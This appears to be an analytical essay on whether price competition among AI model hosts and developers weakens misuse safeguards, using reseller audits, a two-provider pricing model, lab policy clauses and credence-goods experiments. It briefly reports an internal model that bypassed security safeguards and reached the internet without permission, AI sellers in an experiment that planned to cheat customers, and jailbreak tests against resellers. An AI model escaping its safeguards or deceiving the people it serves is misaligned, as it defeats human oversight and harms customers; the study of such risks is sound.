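Anyone who can run a copy of an open-weight model can check with 200 requests whether a host is serving that model. The same requests would reveal almost nothing about whether the host uses a misuse filter. At Anthropic's false refusal rate of 0.05%, there is a 90% chance that the filter would block none of them, so the answers would look the same with or without it.

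A host that spends less on safeguards can keep the saving as profit, even if it wins no new customers. Passing on a small saving may not attract any. When Li and colleagues compared price lists, they treated any price within 5% of the developer's own as identical to it, and buyers may well do the same. Misusers can also be bad customers, for example if they pay with stolen cards, which gives a host a reason of its own to check who signs up. But a fraudster who pays the bill brings in revenue like any other customer.

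### What auditors found at hosts and resellers

The closest direct evidence concerns the models that hosts serve, and it reveals little about safeguards. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared answers from 31 commercial endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models with answers from the weights Meta had published. In the summer of 2024, answers from 11 of the 31 endpoints followed a different statistical pattern. The hosts may have quantized the models to save money, but they may also have fine-tuned them or added watermarks, and the test cannot distinguish between these causes.

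In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied unofficial resellers that claim to sell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, often more cheaply than the developers and in countries the developers do not serve. The researchers traced 17 of these services through the code behind 187 academic papers. They audited three popular ones, each selling the same eight models, for a total of 24 endpoints. They sent test questions to every endpoint and compared the answers with a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (46%) matched the wrong model, and three more matched the right one only loosely.

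| Sold as | Answers most resembled | Endpoints | Would the swap save money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model | 2 | Yes |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which skips the reasoning | 2 | Yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model | 1 | Probably |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma-2-9B, a small open-weight model | 1 | Probably |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An older DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | Unclear |
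| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash, a newer model | 2 | No |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o, a larger model | 1 | No |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5, a larger model | 1 | No |

Only six of the eleven mismatches look like attempts to save money. In four others, the customer seems to have received a newer or larger model than the one billed. When Zhang and colleagues tested the method on endpoints they had set up themselves, it wrongly flagged honest ones 3% of the time, which would mean less than one false alarm in 24. It may confuse closely related models, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini, more often.

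The largest drop in quality occurred with no sign that resellers had swapped the model. Gemini-2.5-flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's API but only about 37% through three resellers, all of which passed the identity test for that model. The cause is unknown. Customers could also miss a real swap. Qwen2.5-7B, which one reseller apparently sold as GPT-4o-mini, scored 43% on a hard science test, close to GPT-4o-mini's 45%. The gap was obvious only in competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

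These resellers are a poor guide to ordinary hosts. Individuals who do not properly identify themselves run 15 of the 17 services, and four of the services have already shut down. The hosts that Li and colleagues measured in late 2025 are more typical. They charged similar prices for popular models, but their service varied a lot. Some were slow on fewer than 0.3% of calls and others on nearly 5%, and some accepted much less text at a time than others. Some reported a failed request as a success and returned nothing. Most customers would notice these problems sooner or later, so they are a weaker example of quality shading than secretly swapping the model. Li and colleagues did not test whether hosts ran the model they advertised.

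Poor performance does not prove that a host was saving money. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to run Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. The engineer wanted the model to call outside tools, such as a search function, as reliably as it did on Moonshot's own service. At first, only 218 of more than 1,200 expected calls worked. Incompatibilities between vLLM and the model's files caused the failures, and about 1,000 calls worked after the repairs. Moonshot's service also had a component that stopped the model from calling tools the customer had not offered. Like a developer's filters, that component did not come with the weights.

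Moonshot responded to such problems by publishing tests for hosts. Moonshot AI's *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025) says the aim is to help customers choose on performance, "not just cost and speed". The test sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares its tool calls with those of the official service. Moonshot released a broader version with the Kimi K2.6 model. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* reports that differences between hosts were widespread and that wrong settings explained many of the odd benchmark scores users had complained about. The new test has six parts, covering settings, image reading, long answers, tool calls and coding, but none of them checks a misuse safeguard. It takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics processors each. Moonshot plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to new models so that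 they can fix mistakes before release. Moonshot competes with these hosts and gains when they look bad, but anyone can rerun most of the test.

### Overcounting tokens

A host can also leave the answer alone and inflate the bill. A model might write "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the same word can be split into four, and the host can bill for four. The customer sees the word and the number of tokens billed, but cannot check how the model split it. Overcounting is fraud rather than shading, since the customer gets full quality and a false bill, but both rely on the customer's lack of information.

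In *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested how much a host could overcharge by overcounting tokens. They assumed a fairly well-informed customer, who can see how likely the model was to choose each token, and wrote an algorithm that reports the same text as more tokens only when the longer split would still look plausible. They ran it on answers to 600 real user prompts. For a small Llama model, the algorithm could add up to 11.2% to the bill when the model was free to choose unlikely tokens, and 0.28% under the strictest setting they reported. This shows that overcounting can be profitable, but not that any provider does it. Charging by the character would remove the incentive.

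Competition increases the temptation to overreport tokens. A dishonest host can advertise a lower price per token, report proportionally more tokens, and collect as much for each answer as its honest rivals while taking their customers. Artola Velasco and colleagues also found that, under looser settings, overcounting raised profit by a larger percentage when margins were thin.

Suppose a provider with $100 in revenue saves $1 by weakening a safeguard. With a 50% margin, its profit rises from $50 to $51, or 2%. With a 5% margin, it rises from $5 to $6, or 20%. The saving is $1 in both cases, so a company that cared only about profit would take it at any margin. Thin margins matter more for companies that would prefer to keep the safeguard, because a thin margin leaves them less profit to pay for it.

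### From worse answers to missing filters

The audits show that hosts can save money in ways that buyers struggle to detect, and that some resellers probably do. This does not prove that they also weaken safeguards. However, customers have a reason to complain about worse answers, and such complaints led Moonshot to investigate its hosts. If a host drops a misuse filter, its customers lose nothing and get fewer false refusals. Complaints therefore push hosts to repair the model but also to loosen the filter, which suggests that safeguards are more vulnerable to quality shading than capability is.

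The savings also differ. Storing weights in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the memory they take up, while dropping an efficient filter saves hardly any computing. A host that would cheat for a large saving might not bother for a tiny one. Investigators cost more than a filter, but many small hosts may never have hired any, so they would have nothing to cut. Their customers would be as unprotected, and as unaware of it, as those of a host that had cut its staff.

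A brief search found no audit that compares filters or account monitoring across hosts of the same model. The closest is a set of jailbreak tests that Zhang and colleagues ran on the three resellers, in which an AI judge scored how harmful the answers were. In one attack, which scrambles the letters of a dangerous request, Gemini-2.5-flash scored 0.90 through Google and about 0.67 through the resellers. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through one reseller. The resellers' lower scores in the first attack do not necessarily mean they have better filters, because a service that gets most medical questions wrong may also be bad at unscrambling requests.

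Some evidence suggests that a developer's safeguards can differ between its products. In *Dual Standards*, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026) put 100 sensitive statements to ChatGPT and Gemini in October 2025, once through the public chat page and once through the API. One AI judge classified 18% of answers from each chat page as moderated, compared with 13% from ChatGPT's API and 9% from Gemini's. Human and AI judges often disagreed about what counted as moderation, and many of the statements were about politics or religion rather than misuse. Proof News had earlier reported that Anthropic and Meta did not extend their chatbots' election safeguards to their APIs.

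Lighter moderation on the API is what one would expect from quality shading, since API customers compare prices and dislike false refusals. It also has an innocent explanation. Developers expect business customers to add their own checks, and an embarrassing answer on the chat page appears under the developer's name.

Refusals can also depend on where a customer buys access. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that Anthropic's API refused biology prompts far more often than any other provider's, and that nearly all of its strict refusals carried the same policy code. The study attributes the high refusal rate mainly to the access path rather than the model's weights. If that is right, a test of a model through one seller is weak evidence of its safeguards at another.

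Some tools for comparing hosts already exist. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that can detect hidden instructions that make a model easier to jailbreak. But this test, like the other tests of model identity, uses the model's weights alone, without added safeguards, as the standard for an honest host. A host with no filter therefore passes, while one that blocks dangerous requests may appear to have tampered with the model.

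An auditor checking safeguards would have to use the bare weights differently. They could run the model privately, send it and every host the same dangerous requests, and count those that the bare model answers but each host blocks. The audit would also need harmless requests, because a high refusal rate may only mean that a host blocks legitimate biology questions. Even then, the audit would not cover account monitoring.

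## Race to the bottom: a model of two providers, and what AI companies' policies show

In a race to the bottom, two or more sellers each lower a standard because their rivals have lowered theirs or are expected to. A hotel that washes its blankets less often, regardless of what other hotels do, is not in such a race. The phrase comes from American company law. States earn fees from the companies that register there, and critics accused them of competing for those fees by loosening the rules for managers. A state that kept strict rules risked losing companies to other states.

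AI companies could race to the bottom on misuse safeguards in the same way. But they compete on both price and speed, and the two kinds of competition threaten different safety measures. A filter adds to the cost of every answer, so dropping it helps a company compete on price. Three months of extra testing before a release barely affects the cost of an answer, but a rival may release first in that time and win the customers.

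### Racing on speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race on speed alone. Three developers divide their computing power between research, safety work and customers, and revenue from customers does not affect their choices. Each gains by reaching very advanced AI early but bears only part of the extra danger its speed creates. That danger is AI systems escaping human control, not customers misusing them. In the baseline, the racing developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A common rule on research would lengthen this to 69 months.

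These figures are illustrative because they assume that full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The more general result is that if one developer alone slows to the pace the common rule would set, its rivals slow only part of the way, and risk falls less than it would under the rule.

In July 2026, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* compared the developers to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, although all would be better off if everyone held back. Lawfare quotes an Anthropic essay that fits this description, in which the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier also did so in a way that outsiders could verify.

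Developers have nevertheless slowed down without waiting for one another. OpenAI introduced new safety practices in August 2026 after finding that its upcoming model Astra posed potentially critical cybersecurity risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September it delayed training its most powerful models because an internal model had bypassed security safeguards and reached the internet without permission. On November 30, Anthropic also postponed training its next model until at least January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports both delays and notes that both companies have acknowledged the competitive disadvantage of slowing down.

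Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic announced its six-week delay less than a month after listing on the stock exchange, and that its shares rose about 7% when the market opened. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the delay as a disaster.

AI developers can race on speed or on price, and a remedy for one race may do nothing for the other, or even make it worse. Gan finds that the race on speed would end if every developer published its research findings at once, because nobody could then get ahead. But developers with near-identical models would have little left to compete on except price. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's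 model it does not slow that race. The audits could do more against price competition if they covered misuse safeguards, since customers cannot inspect these themselves.

### Two providers on a street

The most useful model of price competition comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose work on AI as a credence good also supplied the formula λ × v − ℓ for the perceived advantage of a more reliable product. Two providers sit at opposite ends of a street, with customers living evenly along it. Customers dislike walking to the more distant provider, and the walk stands for everything apart from price and quality that attaches them to a provider, such as a familiar interface or the trouble of rewriting software. Each provider first chooses low or high quality, and then they compete on price.

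| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| t | The nuisance of walking the whole street; a small t means fierce price competition | 1 or 0.1 |
| v | What high quality is worth to a customer | 1 |
| λ | The share of customers who understand this when they choose | 0.2 |
| ℓ | The inconvenience of high quality, such as slower answers | 0.1 |
| c | The extra cost per query of high quality | 0.2 |
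| md | The expected liability per query that high quality avoids: the harm prevented (d) times the share of it that the law would make the provider pay (m) | 0 |
| F | The fixed cost of high quality | 0 |

In the full model, a provider can also buy certification to raise λ. This version omits certification to keep the algebra short. Suppose provider A upgrades to high quality and provider B does not. There is one unit of customers, and each buys one query.

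1. A customer halfway along the street compares the two offers. If A's perceived advantage after the difference in price is zero, the customers split evenly. Each unit of advantage moves the dividing line by 1/(2t), so A's share of the customers is s = 1/2 + (λv − ℓ − A's price + B's price)/(2t).
2. If A raises its price slightly, it earns more from every customer it keeps but loses some customers to B. These effects balance when A's margin per query is 2t × s. By the same reasoning, B's margin is 2t × (1 − s).
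3. A price is a margin plus a cost, and A's cost per query is c − md higher than B's. Putting the two margins into the first equation gives s = 1/2 + G/(6t), where G = λv + md − c − ℓ.
4. A's profit is its margin times its share, or 2t × s², minus the fixed cost. Written out, this is t/2 + G/3 + G²/(18t) − F.

If neither provider upgrades, they split the customers evenly and earn t/2 each. The gain from upgrading alone is therefore

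G/3 + G²/(18t) − F.

G is the sum of the advantages of high quality that can affect A's profit (the benefit that customers recognise and the liability that A avoids), minus the extra cost and the inconvenience. A keeps only about a third of any advantage, because B responds by cutting its price and A has to leave part of the advantage to customers to win them.

### What upgrading costs

With the values in the table, G is 0.2 + 0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.1, so upgrading alone loses money. The size of the loss depends on t.

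| Which provider has high quality | Profits at t = 1 | Profits at t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | A 0.500, B 0.500 | A 0.050, B 0.050 |
| Only A | A 0.467, B 0.534 | A 0.022, B 0.089 |
| Both | A 0.500, B 0.500 | A 0.050, B 0.050 |

When customers are strongly attached to their provider (t = 1), A gives up 6.6% of its profit and keeps 48% of the customers. When they switch easily (t = 0.1), A gives up 56% of its profit and keeps only a third of the customers. If t fell to about 0.03, A would have no customers left. The absolute loss is slightly smaller when customers switch easily (0.028 instead of 0.033), but A's profit is far smaller to begin with.

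As a share of the original profit, and leaving out the fixed cost, the change is

(2/3) × (G/t) + (1/9) × (G/t)²,

so only the ratio of G to t matters. If the market becomes ten times fiercer while the net disadvantage of high quality shrinks to a tenth, a careful provider loses the same 6.6% as before. The fall in the computing cost of Anthropic's weapons filter, from about 24% to about 1%, is a change of that order.

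If both providers upgrade, each has the same extra cost, passes it on in full and earns as much as before. Customers pay 0.2 more and put up with 0.1 of inconvenience but get a benefit worth 1, so they gain 0.7 overall, even though most of them do not understand why.

High quality does not last in this model. Suppose that both providers start with high quality, t is 1, and B cuts quality first. B's profit rises from 0.500 to 0.534, while A's falls to 0.467. A then cuts quality too, which returns both profits to 0.500, but every customer has lost 0.7.

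A provider interested only in profit gains by cutting safeguards whatever its rival does. The rival's behaviour matters more to a provider that wants to keep its quality high but must earn enough to pay for research and satisfy its investors. Suppose t is 0.1 and A needs a profit of at least 0.03. If B is also careful, A earns 0.05 and can stay careful. If B cuts, A earns 0.022 and has to cut too.

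In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, prisoners who betray each other end up worse off than if both had stayed silent, so they would welcome an enforceable agreement. These providers, however, earn the same whether both are careful or both are careless, and with any fixed cost they earn slightly more when both are careless. Because the loss from the race falls on customers, companies have no profit motive to organise a joint promise, but they also have little to lose from a rule that binds everyone. This assumes that everybody keeps buying. If higher prices drove some customers away, a common rule would reduce the providers' profits too.

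### The quality trap

Even one careful provider would raise total welfare, the combined gain to customers and providers. In the example at t = 1, A's upgrade would add about 0.34, because A would serve 48% of customers with a net benefit of 0.7 each, and the slightly longer walks would take almost nothing away from this gain. But A would lose money on the upgrade, so neither provider upgrades. Zhang and colleagues call this a quality trap. With a fixed cost of 0.3, the upgrade would still raise total welfare, but A would lose even more money. Fiercer competition shrinks the welfare gain, to about 0.23 at t = 0.1, because fewer customers choose the careful provider.

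In this model, a provider that upgrades alone gains if more than 30% of customers understand the benefit and loses if fewer do, however fierce the price competition. If 40% understand it instead of 20%, G is +0.1, and the provider gains 6.8% at t = 1 and 78% at t = 0.1. Fiercer competition makes both gains and losses larger, but it does not by itself cause the race to the bottom. In some models of AI supply chains, competition even raises safety.

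The model leaves out several things that could help a careful provider. It covers a single round of competition, so providers cannot build or lose a reputation. Zhang and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that reputations form slowly when users cannot tell good answers from bad ones. The model also allows only two levels of quality, whereas a real provider could drop its expensive safeguards and keep the cheap ones. Finally, it assumes that providers care only about profit.

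### From unreliable answers to misuse

In Zhang and colleagues' model the customers themselves benefit from high quality, whether they know it or not. A filter against weapons help mostly protects strangers. The model can allow for this with one change, which is not theirs: multiply v by b, the share of the benefit that reaches the provider's own customers. Then

G = b × λ × v + md − c − ℓ.

With the other values unchanged, G depends on b as follows.

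| Share of the benefit that reaches customers (b) | G if 20% of customers understand it | G if all customers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | −0.10 | +0.70 |
| 30% | −0.24 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.298 | −0.29 |
| Nothing | −0.30 | −0.30 |

When customers get the whole benefit, informing them turns a loss into a large gain. When they get less than 30% of it, the upgrade loses money even if every customer understands it perfectly. The third row matches the earlier fraud example, in which about 1% of the benefit reached the provider's customers. Informing all of them changes G by less than 0.01, and in the last row informing customers has no effect.

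A provider also loses more by being careful than in the original example. With G at −0.3, a provider that upgrades alone loses 19% of its profit at t = 1 and all its customers at t = 0.1.

Once b is zero, only liability can make the upgrade profitable. Without a fixed cost, the expected liability that the provider avoids (md) has to exceed the extra cost and inconvenience (c + ℓ), which total 0.3 per query here. A fixed cost F raises this threshold by about three times F, because the provider keeps only a third of any advantage. If F is 0.02, for example, md has to reach about 0.36.

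The consequences differ between safeguards. An efficient filter that seldom blocks harmless requests has a small c and a small ℓ. If the two added up to 0.003 instead of 0.3, a hundredth of the liability would be enough. Even with no liability, the filter would reduce its provider's profit by only 2% at t = 0.1, which a company that cares somewhat about preventing misuse might well accept. Investigators' salaries fall mainly under F, and a small host has few queries to spread them over. The inconvenience ℓ also varies by customer, and it may outweigh everything else for a security team whose requests all look like attacks.

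The formula leaves out the providers' own motives, which could change the outcome when the sums are small. A company whose owners care about victims behaves as if md were higher than the law makes it.

### Weakest-link protection

So far, the benefit v has depended only on what one provider does. With weakest-link protection, v also depends on what other providers do, because a misuser whom one provider turns away can go to a less careful one.

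The economist Jack Hirshleifer introduced the idea in 1983 with a story about a low-lying island. Each landowner builds the dike along their own coast, and in a storm the sea comes in over the lowest section. Building higher than that section wastes earth, but its owner has a good reason to raise it because their own fields flood too. Landowners therefore tend to keep up with one another, and they are less tempted to leave the work to others than they would be with most shared goods.

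Providers of AI models lack this reason to keep up. When the provider with the weakest safeguards lets misuse through, the harm falls on other people. That provider may even gain customers, since some of the people its competitors turn away have harmless requests. The weakest-link structure therefore removes much of the value of being careful, without giving the careless provider a motive to improve.

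The amount of misuse that a lone careful provider prevents depends on what share of the people it blocks try another provider, and what share of those succeed there. Suppose 100 people try to misuse a model and its safeguards stop 90.

| Blocked misusers who try elsewhere | Of those, the share who succeed | Misuse prevented overall |
|---|---|---|
| All | All | 0 |
| 90% | 90% | 17 |
| 50% | 60% | 63 |

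The figures are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real shares, but there are reasons to doubt the top row. The best models keep their lead for some months, and until others catch up a misuser has no equally good alternative. Moving also takes effort, because the misuser has to find a careless provider, open an account and perhaps learn to run an open-weight model. People who acted on impulse may not bother, though an organised fraud ring will probably do all of this in an afternoon.

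The argument therefore applies most strongly to older capabilities. Once two dozen hosts sell a model that can write a convincing fraudulent message, a filter against such messages at one host prevents little fraud.

Weakest-link reasoning is also a convenient excuse. Suppose three providers sell equally capable models and none has a filter. Each can truthfully say that a filter on its own model would achieve nothing, since misusers would go to the other two. Filters on all three models would prevent most of the misuse, but this doesn't show up when each provider considers only its own filter.

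### Clauses about competitors

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written rules for what happens to their safeguards when competitors are less careful. These rules are a rough test of the theory because they show which safety measures companies are willing to promise unconditionally.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) introduced a clause allowing the company to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

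The third condition is a version of the weakest-link argument. If misusers can already get what they want from a careless competitor, loosening OpenAI's safeguards adds little to the total risk. The fourth condition limits how far a race can go. Two companies that both followed it could not drive each other's safeguards down, because neither may drop to the other's level. But a third company without this condition could pull both down to just above its own standard. The requirement to announce any adjustment also matters, because customers and regulators could hardly detect the change otherwise.

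Anthropic's rules have changed more. In May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safety and security measures kept the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that language when it took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

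The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The first list includes a plan to "maintain or improve" its protections against help with chemical and biological weapons, with classifiers at least as robust as the first version, exemptions for vetted users, red-teaming and rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses. The second list contains more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model's weights.

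Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about the new version. They worried that without the commitment to pause, Anthropic was more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They became more positive on closer reading, because Anthropic had not lowered any existing protection and now promised to publish regular risk reports and to match competitors' better safeguards if it could do so at similar cost.

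They also point out that the old commitment was weaker than it looked, because from its second version the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same level of capability without equivalent ones. The main change is therefore the starting point. Anthropic used to plan for strong future safeguards and relax them if others were careless, whereas it now starts with a weaker commitment and strengthens its safeguards if others do or if it has a clear lead.

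The split between the two lists roughly matches what the two-provider model predicts. Anthropic (2026) says it could introduce its existing weapons safeguards alone and "at reasonable costs", and it keeps those without conditions. Measures that could make it lose its lead, such as a long pause, now depend on what others do. This match doesn't prove that the model explains the split, because Anthropic also gives another reason for the rewrite: some of the stronger measures may be impossible for any single company, however much it spends.

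### Three scenarios, and one that is missing

An appendix to Anthropic's policy sets out how the company will respond to competitors in three situations. Two of them involve "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines by their effect on AI research. For example, a model would qualify if it could replace Anthropic's whole research staff at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress.

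| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay its own models? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | A strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, if necessary, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | To match or exceed their overall reduction of risk | Yes, if necessary |
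| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

A race to the bottom would begin in a fourth situation, in which competitors are close behind and have weak safeguards. The appendix contains no commitment for that case, but Anthropic's unconditional commitments still apply, and the company says it would strongly consider a pause even in cases the appendix does not cover. If a decision to go ahead rests largely on the argument that competitors create the same risks anyway, Anthropic must also get approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. This requirement makes the weakest-link excuse harder to use, though the people who decide still belong to the company or its own oversight structure.

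The first two situations may not be far off. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a November 10, 2026 filing in which Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, the company had assessed, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. If a highly capable model is imminent, half of the condition for the first situation holds. The other half, clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, is much harder to establish while OpenAI is building similar models.

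The promise to match better safeguards could instead start a race to improve them. If one company develops a cheap and effective filter, Anthropic has committed to trying to match it, and Williams and Freund encourage other companies to make the same commitment. The condition about cost also limits this promise, which covers a new filter that adds 1% to computing costs but probably would not require Anthropic to match a competitor that hired a thousand investigators.

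### Competing for staff

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, accepts that commercial competition drives a race to the bottom, but believes that a "race to the top" can counteract it. In recruitment, for example, he asks candidates who accept a job at Anthropic because of a responsible practice to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

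Engineers who might work on a safeguard can judge it far better than customers can. If the safeguard helped a provider hire them, that benefit would add a term to G in the two-provider model that does not depend on what customers notice or value. This could explain why a developer pays for a safeguard that brings in no revenue. The benefit would be smaller for a host that rents out other companies' models and does not compete for scarce researchers.

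The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic itself, which reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its first one in 2023, and that some companies have since built classifiers similar to its own to guard against help with biological weapons. Fear of regulation or of a scandal could also have produced these changes. Still, safeguards have spread among the largest developers during years of falling prices, which would be unexpected in a simple race to the bottom.

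Anthropic also kept working on safeguards after it rewrote its policy. In October 2026 it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its biological weapons classifiers, almost three months ahead of its target, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Nolan reports that in November it was moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had already moved. Customers would hardly have noticed if it had not moved them.

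Neither company cites cheaper competitors as a reason for loosening its safeguards. Anthropic writes about falling behind, and OpenAI about other developers' high-risk releases, so their clauses are better evidence of a race on speed than of one on price. These clauses also cover only part of misuse. Anthropic's unconditional promise concerns chemical and biological weapons, and its ordinary usage rules cover fraud and most hacking. Many customers also pay far more for both companies' models than the cheapest alternative costs. A host that sells the same open-weight model as two dozen others is much closer to the example with t = 0.1, and the leading developers' policies don't bind it.

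## Evidence from laboratory markets, hospitals and vehicle inspection

Nobody seems to have measured how price competition affects misuse safeguards, but economists have measured its effect on other qualities that customers struggle to judge. They have given students the chance to cheat one another in laboratory markets, counted deaths in English hospitals and compared millions of vehicle exhaust tests. Competition made hidden quality worse in some of these markets and better in others, depending in large part on whether customers wanted that quality.

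### A repair market in the laboratory

The best-known laboratory test comes from Dulleck and colleagues, who had 936 students play sellers and customers in a market much like the mechanic's. Four sellers and four customers trade for 16 rounds, and each round goes as follows:

1. Every seller posts one price for a small treatment and one for a big treatment.
2. Customers decide whether to buy. Their problem is equally likely to be small or big, and they don't know which. Anyone who stays out of the market gets 1.6 points.
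3. The seller learns what the customer needs and picks a treatment. The small one costs the seller 2 points and fixes only small problems. The big one costs 6 and fixes both.
4. The seller charges one of the two posted prices. Customers receive 10 points if the treatment worked and nothing if it didn't, and they pay either way.

Undertreating a customer with a big problem saves the seller 4 points and is the closest thing in the game to a weak safeguard.

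The researchers then tested every combination of four conditions, each either present or absent. Under liability, the seller had to fix the problem. Under verifiability, the seller could charge only for the treatment actually provided. Under reputation, customers could recognise sellers and remember how their own purchases had turned out. Under competition, customers saw all four sellers' prices and chose among them, instead of facing one seller at random.

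With selfish players and none of these conditions, there should be no trade. Customers would expect to get the small treatment and be charged the high price. The small treatment is worth 5 points to them on average, so they would pay 3 at most (prices are whole numbers). The seller would then earn 1 point, less than by staying out. With competition, trade should resume at a price of 3, because one seller can serve several customers, but every big problem would go unfixed. Either liability or verifiability alone should make the market work perfectly.

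The students' behaviour, in the versions without reputation, was rather different:

| Rule | Competition | Customers who bought | Big problems undertreated | Average price paid | Share of possible gains achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 45% | 53% | 7.1 | 18% |
| None | Yes | 73% | 73% | 5.4 | 13% |
| Verifiability | No | 50% | 60% | 6.4 | 16% |
| Verifiability | Yes | 88% | 53% | 5.2 | 34% |
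| Liability | No | 82% | Impossible | 7.8 | 84% |
| Liability | Yes | 99% | Impossible | 5.4 | 92% |

Without any rule, competition cut prices by about a quarter and brought in many more customers, but the market as a whole did no better. Customers earned 1.2 points a round on average, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. Undertreatment rose from 53% to 73%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Dulleck and colleagues conclude that, across all versions of the experiment, competition did not change how common cheating was.

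Liability had by far the largest effect. Under liability, quality held up even when competition pushed sellers' average profit down to 1.2 points, less than they would have earned by staying out of the market. Verifiability had almost no effect on its own. The theory relies on sellers choosing equal margins, but they did so only about 4% of the time. Verifiability worked somewhat better when competition was added.

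Reputation alone made customers more trusting, raising the share who bought from 45% to 63%, but sellers undertreated them as often as before.

About 27% of sellers gave every customer the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though no rule required it and they had no reputation to protect. A similar share always gave the cheap treatment. This supports the idea that some AI providers would maintain a safeguard that brings them no profit. However, the sellers were students playing for 14 euros, and they had no investors to satisfy.

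As in the market for model access, sellers in the game set their own prices and customers cannot judge quality before they buy. But the game's customers bear the harm themselves, and they learn from their payoff whether the treatment worked. In the versions without liability, competition or reputation, 57% of customers bought again after a successful treatment and only 32% after undertreatment. An AI provider's honest customers lose nothing when its misuse filter fails, so they do not have this reason to leave. The experiment therefore probably overstates how well customers would discipline AI providers. Its liability rule is also stronger than any real one, because sellers could not break it.

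Competition in this experiment both gave customers a choice and led sellers to cut their prices. An experiment by Mimra, Rasch and Waibel, summarised in Balafoutas and Kerschbamer's survey, separates the two effects. Sellers could build a reputation in every version, but they set their own prices in some versions and faced fixed prices in others. They undertreated and overcharged more when they set their own prices. At fixed prices, customers were less likely to return to a seller who had undertreated them. Lower prices also made a good reputation less valuable, because each returning customer brought in less money. This is some of the clearest evidence that price competition itself can damage hidden quality, though the people harmed were again the customers.

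### AI models as sellers and customers

Two recent studies put AI models into the same game. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) had a Claude model from 2024 play all eight parts for a single round. No AI customer bought anything in 320 simulated markets without liability, while every AI customer bought in the markets with liability. The AI sellers set their prices too high, and they usually planned to cheat unless their instructions told them to care about fairness or the total payoff.

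Erlei also ran the game with people. With no rules in force, 66% of human customers bought from human sellers, most of whom were honest. When the sellers were AI models instructed to maximise their own payoff, only 44% to 50% of human customers bought. The market then produced about 38% of its potential income, compared with 61% when people played both sides. The AI sellers still earned more than the human ones, because they gave every customer the cheap treatment and charged the high price.

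In another version, human sellers could hand their decisions to an AI model and choose its goal. Many chose to maximise the combined payoff of seller and customer. When customers could see each seller's chosen goal, these sellers took business from the selfish ones, and the market did better than one with only human sellers. The improvement disappeared when the goals were hidden. Showing customers the goals worked here because they themselves stood to gain from an honest seller, which is not the case with most misuse safeguards.

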